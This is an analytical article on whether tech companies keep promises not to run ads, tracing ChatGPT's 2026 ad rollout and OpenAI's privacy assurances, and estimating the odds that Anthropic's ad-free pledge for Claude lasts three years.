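Netflix told shareholders in July 2019 that being free of advertising was a deep part of its brand, and that speculation that this would change was false. In April 2022 it reported that it had lost 200,000 subscribers in three months, and its co-chief executive, Reed Hastings, said he was open to a cheaper plan with ads. The plan went on sale in the United States that November for $6.99 a month. In July 2023 Netflix stopped offering its $9.99 ad-free plan to new US customers, so the cheapest ad-free plan they could buy cost $15.49.

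Two nonprofits have kept ads out for much longer. The Wikimedia Foundation has run Wikipedia without them since 2003. In a 2011 fundraising appeal, Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales wrote that advertising wasn't evil but "doesn't belong here". The Signal Foundation, which Acton helped start with $50m in 2018 after leaving WhatsApp, keeps ads out of its messaging app, Signal. Both depend heavily on donations and have no shareholders who might want advertising revenue.

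The table adds two more opinions, from Sam Altman and David Karp, who founded the blogging site Tumblr. "Years" is the time from the statement to the first ads, or to December 2026 if there have been none. For the nonprofits, it starts when the foundation was set up.

| Service | Kind of statement | What happened | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 1998 | Opinion | Text ads in 2000 | 2.5 |
| Tumblr, 2010 | Opinion | Ads in 2012 | 2 |
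| ChatGPT, 2024 | Opinion | Ads in 2026 | 1.75 |
| Google, 2005 | Promise about banners | Banner test in 2013 | 8 |
| WhatsApp, 2012 | Stated policy, then a promise | Ads outside chats in 2025 | 13 |
| Telegram, 2013 | Promise | Ads in public channels in 2021 | 8 |
| Netflix, 2019 | Stated policy | Cheaper plan with ads in 2022 | 3 |
| Wikipedia, 2003 | Stated policy | No ads | 23 |
| Signal, 2018 | Stated policy | No ads | 9 |

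WhatsApp, Telegram and Netflix all introduced ads where they would bother people least, and kept them out of private chats or more expensive plans. Calculating how often companies reverse such promises requires first deciding whether these cases count as reversals. For a promise such as Anthropic's, which covers all of Claude, it is better to count an ad anywhere in the service as a reversal.

### OpenAI: from a last resort to 89 countries

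Altman's remarks in 2024 were as negative as Brin and Page's. He called ads a last resort and said that combining them with AI was "uniquely unsettling". Search Engine Land's *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT pivot* traces his change in tone. In March 2025 he suggested that OpenAI might take a 2% commission on purchases people found through ChatGPT, and he declined to say what the company "will and will never do". Later that year he said he loved Instagram's ads. The clearest warning users got was his refusal in March to rule anything out, 11 months before the first ads.

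On 2 December 2025, OpenAI postponed its advertising plans so that staff could concentrate on improving ChatGPT, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay*. About six weeks later, in January, OpenAI announced the ads. It began testing them in the United States on 9 February 2026, for adults on the free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month.

The business grew quickly. By the end of August it was earning money at an annual rate of $1bn, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). On 21 October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported that the business had reached 89 countries and that more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gave a total of 83 countries, but it also reported 63 in September, and adding 26 makes 89. The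 Information counted only 20,000 advertisers in late August.

OpenAI was earning $1bn a year from ads, less than a dollar for each of ChatGPT's more than one billion weekly users. Many of them had ad-free plans or lived in countries that didn't have ads yet. Still, the company can earn much more from each free user, and it has reason to try. The Information reported that OpenAI wants ads to help cover its AI costs, and The News International's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to more countries* (2026) connected the expansion to a possible stock market listing.

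### Checking OpenAI's three permanent promises

When its US test of ads began, OpenAI promised in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that three things "will always remain true": ChatGPT's answers would stay independent and unbiased, conversations would stay private, and people would keep meaningful control. The wording is strong, but OpenAI has since changed a good deal around these promises.

**Independent answers.** The first ads appeared below ChatGPT's answers. In September, OpenAI started testing Sponsored Agents, which let people who click an ad chat with a business's AI agent (*Reimagining advertising with AI*). In October it introduced picture ads that appear while ChatGPT is generating an image, a placement also described in *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (Schoon, 2026). *OpenAI's ChatGPT Gets Wider Ads* (Schwartz, 2026) reported a wider standard ad at the end of that month.

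None of these formats puts paid material into ChatGPT's own answers, so the promise appears to hold. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), one system chooses the ads and another writes the replies. This makes accidental influence less likely, but OpenAI could still train the model that writes the replies to favour advertisers. Researchers could test for this by comparing how often ChatGPT recommends a brand before and after the brand starts advertising.

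**Private conversations.** OpenAI said in February that advertisers would get only aggregate figures, such as total views and clicks, and that it would have guardrails against narrow targeting. For *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts*, Cox (2026) bought two ads in ChatGPT to see how the targeting worked. Advertisers could upload lists of email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising IDs, and OpenAI would match them to its users. OpenAI told Cox that it usually deletes the lists within 24 hours and that an advertiser needs at least 25,000 matched users to target them. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ad Targeting by Email and Phone Number* (2026) quotes a part of the reply saying that advertisers can't see who matched.

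The minimum of 25,000 is a real safeguard, and the advertiser already has the addresses it uploads. But the targeting is still more personal than the February announcement led users to expect, which described matching ads to conversations and to people's past use of ChatGPT. Such targeting is also becoming easier. *LiveRamp Expands OpenAI Deal With First-Party Data Targeting* (Osmundson, 2026) covers a report that the data company LiveRamp would help businesses aim ChatGPT ads at their own customers.

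Information also flows from advertisers to OpenAI. Buchodi (2026), in *ChatGPT now knows what you do on other websites via ad collector*, found that advertisers put OpenAI's tracking code on their websites, and that a cookie lets OpenAI connect what people do there to their ChatGPT accounts. Buchodi reproduced this on a phone and had observed the code of 936 advertisers over several months. The identifier used for this tracking recorded that the user had allowed analytics, so the tracking may depend on consent settings. Collecting this data doesn't break OpenAI's promise to keep chats from advertisers, but it means OpenAI learns more about its users because of advertising, which the promise didn't cover.

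The case hardest to reconcile with aggregate reporting involves the advertising platform StackAdapt, which in October began letting its customers show further ads, on televisions and websites, to people who had seen their ads in ChatGPT. Rijo (2026), in *StackAdapt lets advertisers retarget ChatGPT ad viewers on CTV and display*, noted that it was unclear how StackAdapt matched a view to a viewer. If OpenAI supplies information about individual viewers, its February assurance was wrong or is out of date, but OpenAI may have kept its word if StackAdapt identifies viewers from clicks or visits to the advertiser's site.

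OpenAI still withholds some of the data advertisers want. They can't see the search queries it generates from a chat to choose an ad, and it has no plans to report on individual prompts, according to *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* (Southern, 2026).

**Control.** Users can turn off personalised ads and delete the data behind them. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) also promised in January that it would "always offer a way to not see ads", including a paid plan without them. In February, free users could refuse ads by accepting fewer messages a day. People paying for Go had no such option and would have had to upgrade to Plus to subscribe without ads.

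OpenAI has sometimes strengthened these controls. In the February test, it could use past chats to choose ads. At the end of August, as ads were about to reach Europe, *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that OpenAI would ask users to opt in before it personalised ads. Until they agreed, it would base ads on the current topic, their general location and their type of device.

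OpenAI's rule against ads near health, mental health and politics was a weaker assurance from the start, because it applied "during our test" and OpenAI never promised to keep it afterwards. In October the company still said it kept ads out of sensitive and emotionally vulnerable conversations, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026). WeightWatchers was among the advertisers whose results OpenAI publicised, though that doesn't show that ads ran next to questions about health.

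The January principles also included "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." In February, the text under the same heading was about helping people discover products instead. OpenAI may still follow the original rule, but it did not include it among the three things it said would always be true. People who use ChatGPT for longer see more ads, so it is worth checking whether future versions include the sentence.

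### Anthropic's promise

Anthropic published its pledge five days before OpenAI's test began. It released Super Bowl ads with titles such as "Betrayal" and "Deception" and the slogan "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude". Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* described the ads as amusing and uncomfortable. It also noted that Microsoft had been showing ads in its Copilot chatbot for some time.

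The pledge that Claude "will remain ad-free" rules out sponsored links next to a conversation, advertisers' influence on answers, and product placements that users didn't ask for. Anthropic gave the example of someone who mentions having trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would explore the causes, while one with ads would have a reason to look for something to sell. Brin and Page used the phone study to raise much the same worry.

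Anthropic did not clearly rule out commissions. It wants Claude to handle purchases and bookings, and said that users, rather than advertisers, should start any such interaction. A 2% fee like the one Altman suggested could fit that rule and still give Anthropic an interest in what people buy. Anthropic wrote that it would "like to preserve" a situation in which Claude's only incentive is to be helpful, a much weaker commitment than its ban on ads.

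The clause about revisiting "this approach" comes at the end of a paragraph on how Anthropic plans to reach more people without selling their attention. The paragraph mentions cheaper subscriptions, discounts for nonprofits and smaller models for free users. If Anthropic ever invokes the clause, it will probably be because it has decided these aren't enough.

Altman made a similar argument in reply to the campaign. He called the Super Bowl ads dishonest, said OpenAI would never run ads the way they showed, and argued that it had to serve "billions of people who can't pay for subscriptions". A free user might reasonably prefer plenty of messages with ads to a few without them, and OpenAI makes that trade explicit by giving fewer messages to people who opt out of ads. Anthropic could keep its pledge while shrinking Claude's free tier, which might leave free users worse off. But the argument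 only justifies showing ads to people who don't pay, and OpenAI also shows them to Go subscribers, who pay for their plan.

Anthropic can afford its pledge more easily because of who its customers are. Its October filing reports revenue of $11.6bn for the second quarter of 2026 from subscriptions and charges for using its models, according to Rijo. That is about $46bn a year. If Anthropic earned as much from ads as OpenAI did in August, its revenue would rise by about 2%, and Claude has a much smaller audience to offer advertisers. Anthropic also has 11,900 customers that spend more than $100,000, according to a separate article by Rijo, and many of them would dislike any hint that advertisers could influence Claude.

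Anthropic made an operating profit of $974m in the second quarter and held about $132bn in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. But Mowshowitz put its computing commitments at roughly $800bn, which is more than 17 years of revenue at the second-quarter rate. Anthropic needs to keep growing very fast to pay for them, and he wrote that growth had slowed in the third quarter. Programmatic Spain's *Anthropic mantiene su rechazo a la publicidad* suggests that these commitments and the share sale could test the pledge, while advertisers become more interested in Claude's users.

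The filing contains no plan to sell ads, but the company could make one later. No one has reported a clause in Anthropic's charter that mentions advertising. Ello, a small social network, wrote a ban on selling ads into its charter when it became a public benefit corporation in 2014. It never found a large audience and closed in 2023. A company that bans ads in its charter still has to find another source of revenue.

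### A starting rate

The four company statements in the middle of the table lasted 32 years in total, and all four ended in some kind of reversal. That is 4/32, or 0.125 reversals a year, which gives a promise a 69% chance of lasting three years. With so few reversals, the usual 95% interval for that chance is wide, from 38% to 90%.

People remember these companies because they reversed their policies, so 0.125 reversals a year is probably too high. Wikipedia and Signal add 32 years without a reversal, which halves the rate to 0.0625 and gives a promise an 83% chance of lasting three years. That rate is probably too low for OpenAI and Anthropic, which have investors to satisfy. A rate of 0.1 lies between the two, closer to 0.125, and gives a promise a 74% chance of lasting three years.

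The next step is to raise or lower the rate for each promise. In the table, a multiplier below 1 means the promise is safer than average in that respect, and one above 1 means it is riskier. Nobody has measured these multipliers. They are listed so that readers who disagree with one can change it and redo the calculation.

| Promise | Wording | Financial pressure | Binding devices | Yearly rate | Chance of lasting three years |
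|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI will offer some way to avoid ads | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.04 | 89% (79–94%) |
| OpenAI will keep all three permanent promises | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.12 | 70% (49–84%) |
| Anthropic will keep ads out of Claude | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.064 | 83% (68–91%) |

The ranges come from doubling and halving the yearly rate. They are illustrative, and a careful reader could defend a wider one.

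OpenAI's promise of an ad-free option is the safest because it is specific and profitable to keep. People pay for Plus partly to avoid ads, so OpenAI would lose money by removing every ad-free plan. It could much more easily raise the price of the cheapest ad-free plan, as Netflix did, without breaking the promise.

The three permanent promises are riskier. For this estimate, they count as broken if OpenAI lets payment change ChatGPT's answers, gives advertisers identifiable chats, or stops letting users turn off personalised ads. "Always" is strong wording, but "meaningful control" is vague, so the first multiplier stays at 1. The second is 1.5 because the advertising business is growing fast and every advertiser would like better targeting. The third is 0.8 because a false statement about answers or privacy could lead to a case under the law against deceiving consumers. It isn't lower because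 violations would be hard to detect and the penalties may be modest.

For Anthropic, the plain future tense of "will remain ad-free" strengthens the pledge and the clause about revisiting it weakens it, so the two roughly cancel out. Ads would bring in little compared with its other revenue, but $800bn of commitments is a reason not to set the multiplier for financial pressure below 0.8. The last multiplier is for the Super Bowl campaign, which made a reversal more embarrassing. The founders' voting control doesn't lower the rate further, since it would protect a decision to keep the pledge or to drop it.

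### How the choice of cases changes the estimate

The same adjustments give different results if the comparison starts from a different class. The last column applies Anthropic's multipliers (1.0 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) to each class.

| Comparison class | Reversals and years | Yearly rate | Average promise, three years | Anthropic's pledge, three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies' promises and stated policies | 4 in 32 | 0.125 | 69% | 79% |
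| The same, with Wikipedia and Signal | 4 in 64 | 0.0625 | 83% | 89% |
| Companies, with opinions included | 7 in 38 | 0.18 | 58% | 70% |
| Companies, ignoring ads outside private chats | 2 in 39 | 0.05 | 86% | 91% |

Including the opinions of Brin and Page, Karp, and Altman makes companies look much less reliable. All three of their companies introduced advertising within three years of those opinions being stated, but none of the opinions was a promise, so they are a poor guide to whether Anthropic will keep its pledge.

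The last row changes only the definition of a reversal. Under this definition, WhatsApp and Telegram are still keeping their promises, because neither shows ads in private conversations. It would suit a user who cares only about interruptions, but it fits Anthropic's pledge poorly, because a single sponsored link beside a chat would break that pledge.

Anthropic's result therefore ranges from 70% to 91% depending on the class, which is about as wide as the range from doubling and halving the rate. An optimist and a pessimist could disagree largely because they have different old companies in mind.

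### What should change the estimate

Some events would be much more informative than another statement from either company:

- **Hiring people to sell ads.** Search Engine Land noticed OpenAI recruiting for an advertising platform before it announced one. The same at Anthropic would be a serious warning, although it also hires people to promote Claude.
- **A change in the wording.** If Anthropic replaces "will remain ad-free" with "is ad-free", or adds advertising to the possible sources of revenue in a later filing, the risk has risen.
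- **Commissions on purchases.** These might not break Anthropic's pledge, but they would give it experience of earning money from what Claude recommends.
- **Slower growth.** Netflix changed its mind in the same quarter that it reported losing subscribers. A fall in Anthropic's business revenue would matter more than a rise in its costs that customers are paying for.
- **More detailed reports for advertisers.** If OpenAI starts reporting on individual prompts or lowers the minimum of 25,000 matched users, its privacy promise is weakening.
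- **An outside test of ChatGPT's answers.** A large study that found no change in recommendations after brands began advertising would justify more confidence than OpenAI's assurances do.
- **A ban in Anthropic's charter.** If changing it needed the consent of the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, the rate could reasonably fall by half or more.

A rough calculation shows how far one of these should move the estimate. An 83% chance that Anthropic keeps its pledge is odds of about 5 to 1. Suppose Anthropic posts a job for a head of ad sales, and that it would be four times as likely to do so if it were going to introduce ads within three years as if it were not. The odds fall to 5 to 4, or about 56%. If Anthropic merely repeats that Claude has no ads, the estimate should hardly move, because it would probably keep saying so until shortly before a change. Netflix was still denying any plans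 to sell ads less than three years before it started selling them.
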